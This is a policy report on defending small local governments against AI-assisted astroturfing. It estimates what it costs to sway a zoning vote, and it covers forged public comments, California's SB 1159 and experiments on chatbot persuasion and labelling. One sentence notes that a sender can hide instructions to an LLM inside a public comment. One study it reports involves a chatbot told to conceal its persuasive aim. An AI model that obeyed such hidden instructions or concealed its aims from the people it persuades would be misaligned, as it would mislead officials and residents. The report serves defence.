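As letters lose weight with local officials, acts that still take effort should gain it. In Palm Beach County, Florida, commissioners rejected a data centre called Project Tango by 5 votes to 1 in July 2026, after a meeting that lasted more than 12 hours, Sanchez reports. Residents who sit through such a meeting show that they care, and an LLM can't attend for them. In Knox County, a commissioner gave more weight to face-to-face conversations than to emails. Sponsors can pay people to attend, as Entergy's contractors did in New Orleans, but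 the contractors paid $60 to $200 a person, far more than an email costs.

The people most likely to lose are residents who can't come to a meeting. At a hearing recorded in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2026), California state senator Christopher Cabaldon described a hypothetical city of fewer than 10,000 people that gets 30,000 automated comments two days before a vote. Staff would have to find the three or four comments from real residents in that time. He asked what would happen to the other 1% of comments even if staff sorted 99% correctly. Cabaldon was arguing for his own bill on AI comments, and no town that small is known to have received that many.

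### The price of a zoning vote

These findings allow a rough estimate of the cost of changing a zoning decision. Suppose a developer wants a seven-member council to rezone a site in a city with 10,000 registered voters. It sends 7,500 texts for $525 and gets 25 residents to email the whole council. Assume that the emails work as well as the Michigan calls, giving each opposed member an independent 12% chance of switching.

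If four members oppose the rezoning, the developer needs one of them to switch. The chance that all four hold firm is 0.88⁴, or 60%, so the developer wins 40% of the time. Dividing $525 by 0.40 gives an average of about $1,300 for each decision changed. The cost rises quickly when the developer starts further behind:

| Members already in favour | Switches needed | Chance of winning | Average cost per decision changed |
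|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 7 | 1 | 40% | $1,300 |
| 2 of 7 | 2 | 11% | $4,700 |
| 1 of 7 | 3 | 2.6% | $20,000 |
| None | 4 | 0.5% | $98,000 |

A developer can't turn the 40% into a certainty by spending more, because extra calls added nothing in Michigan.

The cost at the low end could be even lower. The 12 points are an average over all the legislators, including those who would have voted for the bill anyway. If half would have done so, the rest switched at twice the average rate, which raises the chance in the top row to 67% and cuts the cost to about $790. A sponsor with a list of supporters as responsive as CiviClick's could get 22 emails for about $39, or roughly $100 for each decision changed at the original 40% chance.

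The cost has no upper limit, because the emails may have no effect. It also rises if the sponsor doesn't know how members lean. Suppose a group opposes every rezoning and sends 25 emails each time. If seven-member councils split as often as the California councils did, about 7% of cases would pass by 4 to 3, at most 12% by 5 to 2, and 81% unanimously. The emails would then defeat no more than about one rezoning in 22, and each defeat would cost at least $11,500.

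*Writing Your Representatives* uses a separate model to estimate that changing the outcome of a vote in the Michigan legislature takes 17,000 messages, or about 115 per member. A resident can email all seven council members at once, so 115 emails would give each member the same number, at a cost of about $2,400 ($21 each). This falls within the range above, but a round of texts in the example city would produce only 25 emails.

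All of these figures are weak, for several reasons:

- **The effect comes from a different setting.** Constituents phoned state legislators about a bill with little organised opposition. In a zoning case, the people who live next door write too, and they come to the hearing.
- **Council members influence each other.** If they tend to switch together, the chance of winning over just one of them is lower than 40% and the chance of winning over several is higher.
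- **Officials have other information.** They usually have a staff report, and in a variance case the number of letters shouldn't count at all.
- **The price per email is a guess.** It relies on the unconfirmed 7 cents a text from Wisconsin and assumes that one in three people who reply will send an email.

AI changes the estimate less than the size of the council does. A persuasive chatbot might raise the number of emails from 25 to 37, but if 22 calls work as well as 65, the extra 12 emails add nothing. The chatbot could matter in a town with 2,000 registered voters, where 1,500 texts would produce about five emails without it and seven or eight with it. Bergan and Cole did not test any target between 0 and 22 calls, so nobody knows whether five are enough.

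Even $20,000 may be a good investment for a developer whose land would gain much more than that in value. A neighbourhood group rarely has that much money, but its members can write their own letters and attend the hearing for free.

### A city manager and his chatbot

In a small government, a few overworked employees often prepare what the officials vote on, so influencing those employees may be cheaper than changing votes. Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026) describes Kingsland, Georgia, a city of about 20,000 people. Lee Spell, its manager since 2014, often does work that a larger city would give to a lawyer, a grant writer or a communications officer. The reporter, Steven Hsieh, asked more than 120 local governments for records of chatbot sessions that had helped to write laws. Spell sent the whole ChatGPT history from his free account, which held 1,974 sessions between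 November 2023 and September 2026.

Spell had heard talk of a data centre coming to Kingsland, which had no building standards for one. In December 2025 he found regulations that officials had proposed in DeKalb County, in the Atlanta area, and told ChatGPT to rewrite them as an ordinance for Kingsland. ChatGPT produced the draft in less than a minute, and it wrote and edited most of the final document, including the standards for water and noise. The council passed the ordinance 3 to 0 less than three months later. One member praised the work but said he didn't know who had put it together.

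Hsieh's account contains no sign that an outside interest shaped the ordinance, but Kingsland's rules depended on which document Spell happened to find. A trade association could publish a well-drafted model ordinance that favours its members and wait for managers like him to paste it into a chatbot. A lawyer could write it in a few hours, and the same text could serve thousands of towns. Council members would then hear the association's ideas from their own staff, whom they may trust more than a lobbyist if the staffer result in Camp and colleagues' experiment is real.

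Thin staffing also affects how officials read their mail. More than 40% of American public employees used AI tools at work in 2025, up from 28% in the second quarter of 2024, according to Transformer. Congressional staff already use AI to sort constituents' letters, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. A city manager who did the same would save hours, but a summary like "25 in favour, 6 against" omits details that help an official recognise a neighbour, such as a street name or a reference to last month's meeting.

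## Defences that suit small jurisdictions

A chatbot can sort a city manager's mail into letters for and against a proposal, but it can't verify that the people named on the letters wrote them. The air district in Southern California had a cybersecurity team to investigate that. A town with one clerk needs checks that take a few hours and cost little. The checks also must not discourage real residents, because few of them write or speak to a council as it is.

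### Contacting a sample of senders

The most direct check is to ask people whether they sent the comments submitted in their names. When the air district asked, three of the five people who replied said they had not. This gives a 95% interval of roughly 15% to 95% for the share of false comments. Even so, associations of California cities and counties later told legislators that "many" people had disowned their emails.

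The number of replies needed for a given precision comes from a standard formula. When the true share is near half, an estimate that is accurate to 10 percentage points either way needs

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1² ≈ 96 replies

or about 100. The district heard from 5 of the 172 people it contacted, so at that rate it would have had to write to about 3,400.

More replies would not fix the bias from people who don't answer. People whose names a campaign has misused have a reason to reply, while people who did send the email may see no need to. But invented people never reply. The share of checked comments that were false could be anywhere from 2%, if all 167 people who didn't reply had agreed to the emails, to 99%, if none had.

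Small towns have an easier task because they get fewer comments. For a batch of *N* comments, the number of replies needed falls to 96 / (1 + 95/*N*), which is 65 for 200 comments and 20 for 25. A clerk with 25 emails might as well contact every sender, which takes about two hours at five minutes a call.

Finding out whether a campaign has forged any comments takes fewer replies from the people named on them than estimating how many it forged. If 60% of the comments are forged, four replies have a 97% chance of including at least one person who denies writing theirs. If 10% are forged, it takes 29 replies to reach 95%. A few calls can therefore expose a campaign that forges most of its comments, but may miss one that mixes a few forged names with many real ones.

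The clerk should send each person the text of the comment, because people forget what they have clicked on. The clerk should ask only whether they sent it, since a call from the town hall about someone's opinions could feel like pressure. This check catches forged names but not astroturf comments that residents have agreed to sign.

### Confirmation emails and identity checks

Software can do part of the work of verifying public comments. In the summer of 2026, New Mexico's Environment Department was considering an air quality permit for Project Jupiter, a data centre for Oracle and OpenAI. Residents complained that supportive comments had appeared under their names without their consent, and the department ordered a public hearing, according to KANW's *New Mexico Environment Department to hold hearing for Project Jupiter data center* (2026). In August, the department began emailing everyone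 who comments and gives an email address, asking them to confirm the comment or report that they did not send it, according to its *NMED bolsters public comment protections* (2026).

A state legislator's experience suggests that confirmation emails can expose forged comments. News From The States reports that Cristina Parajón learned of a comment in her name because her aide received emails thanking them for comments that neither had sent. That comment carried her official email address, but a forger who entered his own address would get the confirmation email and could approve the comment.

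An automatic confirmation email costs almost nothing once it is set up, and it takes residents little effort. A town should still keep unconfirmed comments and mark them as such, since some people rarely check their email. It can also pass forged comments to state investigators, who have powers that a clerk lacks. New Mexico's justice department opened an investigation into allegedly fake comments about Project Jupiter, according to KRWG's *NMDOJ to investigate allegations of fake Project Jupiter comments* (2026). Oracle said a campaign website had forwarded every comment it received to the department, including hundreds against the project.

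Another option is to ask commenters where they live. Nader Afzalan, a planning technology specialist quoted by Planning Magazine, suggests asking for a postcode or for the commenter's stake in the issue, and letting those who pass the check stay anonymous. A postcode question screens out outsiders who answer honestly, but it hardly slows an organised campaign, which can take voters' addresses from a voter file.

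Checking names against the voter roll is stricter, but it would exclude many real people. Martin and Venugopal matched about 70% of speakers at California council meetings to voter records. Some matches failed because the transcripts contained misheard names, a problem a clerk would not have with written comments. But teenagers, non-citizens and people who have just moved would still be missing from the roll. Names of African origin also made up a larger share of unmatched speakers (6.2%) than of matched ones (3.7%).

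Requiring an identity document would stop more forgeries but also deter more residents. Kelly Hickler, a planner who co-wrote a guide to online comments, told Planning Magazine that fear of data leaks can put people off. The town would also have to store the documents safely, which is a lot to ask of one clerk.

Open-meeting laws also limit these checks. California's Brown Act, which governs meetings of local bodies, lets people comment under an alias or without giving a name or address, according to the campaign group Oakland Privacy. A town there can ask for a postcode but can't refuse to hear someone who doesn't give one.

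### California's SB 1159

The governor of California signed SB 1159, a law about AI and public participation, on 30 September 2026. No one in either house voted against it on the floor (roll calls in LegiScan's *CA SB1159*, 2026). GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) has the full text. Most California laws take effect on the 1 January after they are signed.

The law has three main parts:

- **Who counts as a person.** In seven state laws on public records, open meetings, rule-making and environmental review, including the Brown Act, terms such as "person" and "member of the public" do not cover AI systems, autonomous agents or robots.
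- **Help with writing.** People may use AI for their own dealings with government, including as a disability aid, provided they do so about as often as an ordinary person would.
- **False representation.** Nobody may knowingly use AI to make it appear that a real person attended, submitted something or otherwise took part.

Christopher Cabaldon, the bill's author and a former mayor of West Sacramento, told Planning Magazine that AI removes the effort that gives public comment its meaning. Supporters included associations of cities, counties, special districts and municipal clerks, California YIMBY, and a teachers' union. *Bill to Stop AI Bots from Flooding Public Comment Moves Forward*, from Cabaldon's office, also lists the Sierra Club.

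Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) sets out the case against the bill made by Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, which defends free speech and access to public records. They argued that the bill created barriers to participation without doing much about fraud. Officials would have no clear criteria for deciding which comments came from humans, and could decide accurately only by questioning the senders. The coalition feared that an agency could declare somebody to be an AI and leave their comment out of the record. Both groups also said that mass emails and fraud existed long before AI, and that agencies already had ways to deal with excessive records requests.

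These objections predate the committee's June amendments, which added the protection for people who use AI and the ban on false representation. The version that the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1159* (2026) analysed in March had neither. The amendments address the concern about residents who write with a chatbot's help, but most of the other objections still apply.

The law allows agencies to use "disclosure verification" tools to detect AI. An earlier law requires AI companies to provide these tools, which the committee's staff describe as covering audio, images and video. They would not have helped with the 20,000 emails in Southern California, which were text. A chatbot's letter also looks the same whether a resident or a sponsor asked for it.

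The ban on false representation covers only people who use AI. A firm that forged names on an ordinary form letter would not break it, though it might break other laws. In the Southern California case, the firm denies using AI. The section on false representation sets no penalty. The committee's staff also pointed out that no agency treated AI as a person beforehand, so the law's effect is unclear.

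SB 1159 costs a small town nothing and gives it a reason to disregard comments that an automated agent has sent on nobody's behalf, but it doesn't help the clerk recognise them. The safest course is to keep every comment in the record, note any doubts, and ask the named senders whether they sent them. California's environmental review law requires agencies to consider the comments they receive during the review period, so deleting a real one could lead to a lawsuit.

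### Reading comments for their reasons

Forging letters in bulk works only if officials count them. If a planner lists the arguments instead, a hundred letters about the same drainage problem add one line to the staff report, just as a single letter would. If the problem is real, it hardly matters who paid for the letters.

English planning officers already work in this way, and officials deciding a variance in the United States are supposed to. Nobody seems to have tested whether the approach makes boards harder to manipulate. It needs no information about the writer, so it doesn't deter anyone from commenting, and it suits residents who have a good point but few allies. Martin and Venugopal found that participation surges when land use is on the agenda, so a surge in comments is not in itself suspicious.

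At three minutes a letter, a clerk can read 25 letters in an hour and a quarter, but 20,000 would take 1,000 hours. An LLM could group a large batch by argument, and the clerk could then read a few letters from each group and every letter that mentions a particular street or property. The clerk should check the groups against the original letters, because a sender can hide instructions to the LLM in a letter. Asking writers to attach any planning decision they cite would shift some of the work of catching invented cases back to them.

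This method can't measure how many people care, which is a legitimate question in a rezoning. To find out, a council has to ask people who did not volunteer their views.

### Random-sample surveys and citizens' panels

In a random-sample survey, the town decides whom to ask, so a sponsor can't fill the results with its own supporters. Suppose a clerk picks 500 addresses at random from the town's list and mails each a one-page questionnaire. At the $1.15 a piece used earlier, that costs $575, and a reminder doubles it to $1,150, before return postage. If a fifth of the households reply, the town has 100 answers, accurate to about 10 points either way. Getting within 5 points takes about 400 answers and four times the money.

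A developer might spend $525 on text messages that prompt 25 people to send emails. For a similar sum, the town can find out whether most residents share their views or very few do.

Officials seem more likely to use such results when somebody gives them the results, as in the New Mexico experiment, than when they have to look them up, as with Kalla and Porter's dashboard. So the figures should go into the staff report that members read before they vote.

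People who reply to a survey differ from people who don't. Slanted wording can also distort the answers, so somebody outside the dispute, perhaps at the county or a nearby university, should check the questions. A survey takes about a month and is not appropriate in a variance case.

A citizens' panel suits questions that need more than a yes or no. The town invites people at random, chooses a group that resembles the population, and pays them to hear evidence and write recommendations. The following budget for 24 people meeting for four days uses assumed rates:

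| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| 2,000 invitations at $1.15 | $2,300 |
| 24 members, four days at $125 | $12,000 |
| Two facilitators, eight days each at $600 | $9,600 |
| Room and meals | $2,000 |
| Total | $25,900 |

No small town would spend that on one rezoning. It could be worthwhile for something like a data-centre ordinance, especially if several towns share the bill. It would also be hard to use text messages to influence 24 people who spend four days hearing both sides. A sponsor would do better to influence the choice of expert witnesses, so the town should let both sides name some of them.

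### Binding votes as verified opinion

Sanchez calls the ballot probably the most verified form of public comment, because every voter is registered, each vote counts once, and nobody can produce 20,000 votes overnight.

In November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose to limit development in 40 of them. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists 21 in Ohio, where some towns banned data centres outright and others banned those using more than 25 megawatts. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, whose voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Sanchez reports that 31 of the 38 measures that had qualified by September reached the ballot through residents' petitions.

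Some of the ballot measures were advisory, as in parts of Illinois, so councils there can ignore the result, but the votes still show what residents think far more reliably than emails to the council do.

Verifying who voted doesn't prevent persuasion. The Oregon voting guides shifted about 2.5% of voters on a typical measure. A campaign with that effect could have decided a measure that passed with 52% of the vote, but not one that passed with 60%.

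Many of the data-centre votes were decided by much more than such a margin. In Monterey Park, California, a ban passed by 10,321 votes to 1,362, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. Reversing the result would have required 4,480 people to switch sides. At Wisconsin's reply rate and a 5-point effect, persuading that many would have taken about 5 million texts in a city where fewer than 12,000 people voted on the question. The vote in Grove City, Ohio, was closer, with 55% backing a rule that large projects must go to a public vote.

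Votes have practical and legal limits too:

- **Detail.** Sanchez points out that a yes-or-no vote can't settle noise limits, water sources or benefits for the community.
- **Price.** Adding a question to a scheduled ballot costs little. A separate postal vote in a town with 10,000 voters would cost at least $11,500 in mailing alone.
- **Law.** In *City of Eastlake v. Forest City Enterprises* (1976), the US Supreme Court allowed an Ohio suburb to put all zoning changes to a public vote, but states differ on what voters may decide, and variances are generally excluded. Voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, passed a data-centre referendum by two to one, and business groups challenged it in court.
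- **People without a vote.** Somebody who would move into a proposed block of flats usually can't vote on it yet.

### Labels and warnings for AI outreach

Many governments have responded to AI persuasion by requiring labels. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking with a chatbot. In California, it is illegal to mislead people online into thinking a bot is human in order to influence their vote.

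Experiments suggest that labelling messages as AI-generated does little to make them less persuasive. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four little-known policies. Some were told that an expert AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average, and the AI label changed that by 0.1 points (−1.7 to 2.0) compared with no label. Older people were about 3 points less persuaded when the message was labelled as AI-written than when it was labelled as human-written, which could matter slightly in local races with older electorates.

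Telling people what a chatbot is trying to do works better. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults each discuss one of 60 policy issues with the same persuasive chatbot.

| What people saw | Shift towards the chatbot's side, points |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 |
| A prominent label that it was AI | 13.1 |
| The label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

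The label probably failed because it gave people no new information. At least 98% in every group knew they had talked with a chatbot. Everyone had also read that the conversation came from a campaign promoting the policy, so a "paid for by" line might not have the effect of the fuller disclosure. That disclosure quoted an instruction to hide the persuasive goal, and people who saw it also judged the campaign more harshly. Few campaigns would reveal such an instruction unless the law required it.

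A warning from a third party may be enough to weaken AI persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans, one of which covered housing density and zoning. Before talking with an AI, some participants read a paragraph explaining that LLMs can be confident but wrong, that people can instruct them to persuade, and that they may present only one side. The warning cut the change in opinion by 48% (37% to 59%). Also telling participants which side the AI would argue for made no clear difference, and their general trust in AI did not fall significantly.

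A clerk could print that paragraph in the official voter guide or on the town's website for nothing. It would probably have less effect there, because people in the experiments read it just before they talked with the AI, not weeks earlier.

Longer training seems a poor use of a town's money. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a game in which people play an LLM in training, picking the next word and choosing between answers. Among 274 Americans, players had 42% lower odds of giving in to a persuasive AI than people who watched a video about AI history. The interval is wide, from 4% to 65%, and the AI was asking for money or recommending hotels, not discussing politics.

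Warnings and training can prevent very few switched votes in a small race. In the school board example, AI texts switched only 1.8 votes, so a warning that halved the effect would prevent about one switch. Training would have to reach all 2,000 likely voters to protect the 36 who talked with the chatbot, so it makes more sense as part of a library's course on avoiding scams. Warnings would be more useful if campaigns found a way to get far more people to talk with chatbots.

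### Disclosure of who pays, and local news

Rules on paid outreach aim at hidden sponsors, whether or not those sponsors use AI, but the US Constitution limits these rules. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court sided with a woman whom Ohio had fined $100 for handing out unsigned leaflets against a local school tax. States can still require organisations that buy election advertising to identify themselves.

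Disclosure rules often miss small campaigns. Arizona's Voters' Right to Know Act, which voters passed in 2022, requires groups that spend heavily on campaign advertising to name the original sources of their larger donations. Outside statewide races, this requirement starts at $25,000 in spending, and the texts in the school board example cost $144. A threshold low enough to cover those texts would also burden a parent who prints leaflets at home. A fair rule for small places might apply only to people who hire a firm.

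A town can ask on its hearing comment form, "Did an organisation ask you to write, and which one?" People can lie or leave it blank, but most genuine residents have no reason to. The clerk can then tell the board that 22 of 25 letters came through the same group. In Knox County, this question would have revealed the nonprofit's name but not who paid for its texts.

Local and national journalists did more than disclosure rules to expose the campaigns in New Orleans, Knox County and Cleveland. But exposure often comes late. Green reported Chevron's donation to the Bay Area group in October 2026, months after air district staff recommended the delay that the group wanted. Paying a reporter would compromise the reporting, but a town can post all comments online within a day or two, with addresses removed, so that reporters and neighbours can spot names that look wrong.

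The clerk can also partly make up for missing election coverage by sending all candidates the same five questions and publishing their answers in full. Voters would then have something to read besides leaflets, and chatbots would have another source to draw on. The effect of any of this on AI persuasion has not been measured.

### Moving local elections to national election days

A jurisdiction can change turnout more by moving its election date than by doing anything else. Turnout on presidential election days was more than twice the odd-year figure in the large cities that Hajnal and Green studied, and more than four times as high in North Carolina's school board races.

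However, higher turnout does not make texting less effective. The table shows the school board example with turnout raised from 10% to 60% and each candidate's share of the vote unchanged. The last two rows assume that the trailing side mails every nonvoter who supports it.

| | 10% turnout | 60% turnout |
|---|---|---|
| Votes cast | 2,000 | 12,000 |
| Switches needed to reverse the result | 51 | 301 |
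| Switches from texting every voter | 1.8 | 10.8 |
| New votes needed instead | 101 | 601 |
| New votes from mailing nonvoting supporters | 45 to 81 | 20 to 36 |

Texting closes about 3.5% of the gap at both low and high turnout, because the gap and the number of conversations both grow sixfold. Mobilisation by mail could supply 45% to 80% of the votes needed at low turnout, but only 3% to 6% at high turnout. Moving an election to a high-turnout date therefore protects against an organised minority that gets its supporters to the polls, such as a union or a developer's allies, much more than against persuasion.

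Holding school board elections on the same day as national ones might make persuasion a little easier, since many of the extra voters will know nothing about the school board candidates. Some will leave that part of the ballot blank, so effective turnout would be below 60%. Local candidates would also compete with national campaigns for attention.

Moving a town's elections to the same day as statewide ones usually saves the town money because the county is already running an election that day. But state law often fixes the date, and the council may need to change the town's charter. A 2015 California law requires many local governments to switch if their own elections draw far fewer voters than statewide ones, though courts have exempted cities with their own charters.

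High turnout can also make it harder for residents to get an issue on the ballot. Ohio sets the number of signatures needed for a constitutional amendment as a share of the votes cast for governor. Kasler (2026) reports in *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* that, after record turnout in November 2026, a group that wants a statewide limit on data centres will need more signatures.

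### Which defence for which threat

| Threat | Defence | Cost | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments under real people's names | Automatic confirmation email, then calls to up to 30 senders | Two or three hours a case | Clerk |
| Comments from outside the town | Optional postcode question | Almost nothing | Clerk |
| Residents recruited by a hidden sponsor | Question about who asked them to write; staff report organised by argument | One or two hours a case | Clerk or planner |
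| Thousands of comments at once | Grouping by argument with an LLM, plus a sample check | Several days of staff time | Clerk with county help |
| A few letters that seem to speak for the whole town | Random-sample survey by post | $575 to $1,150 | Clerk, with outside help on wording |
| Pressure on a complicated ordinance | Citizens' panel | About $26,000 | County, or several towns together |
| Pressure on a major land use decision | Binding vote on a scheduled ballot | Little | Council or petitioners, where state law allows |
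| AI texts to voters | Warning and candidates' answers in the voter guide | A few hours | Clerk |
| A small, well-organised voting bloc | Elections on national election days | Usually saves money | Council or state legislature |

### A package for a town with one clerk

A town with one clerk could start with these steps, which cost nothing beyond staff time until the fifth:

1. Put a comment form online that asks what the board should change and why, with optional questions about postcode and who asked the person to write. Keep accepting letters and emails.
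2. Set up an automatic reply that returns the text to the sender and asks them to report it if they did not write it.
3. When more than about 20 comments arrive on one item, contact up to 30 of the senders. Pass any denials to the town's attorney, who can ask the state to investigate.
4. Give the board one page before the hearing that lists the arguments, the number of confirmed residents, and any organised campaign on either side. Post the comments online.
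5. For a rezoning that divides the town, send the 500-letter survey. Two of these a year would cost between $1,150 and $2,300.
6. Before each election, publish the warning about AI and the candidates' answers.

Steps 3 and 4 would take the clerk most of a working day for each contested case. If that is too much, the clerk should make the calls first, since the people whose names were forged are harmed most.
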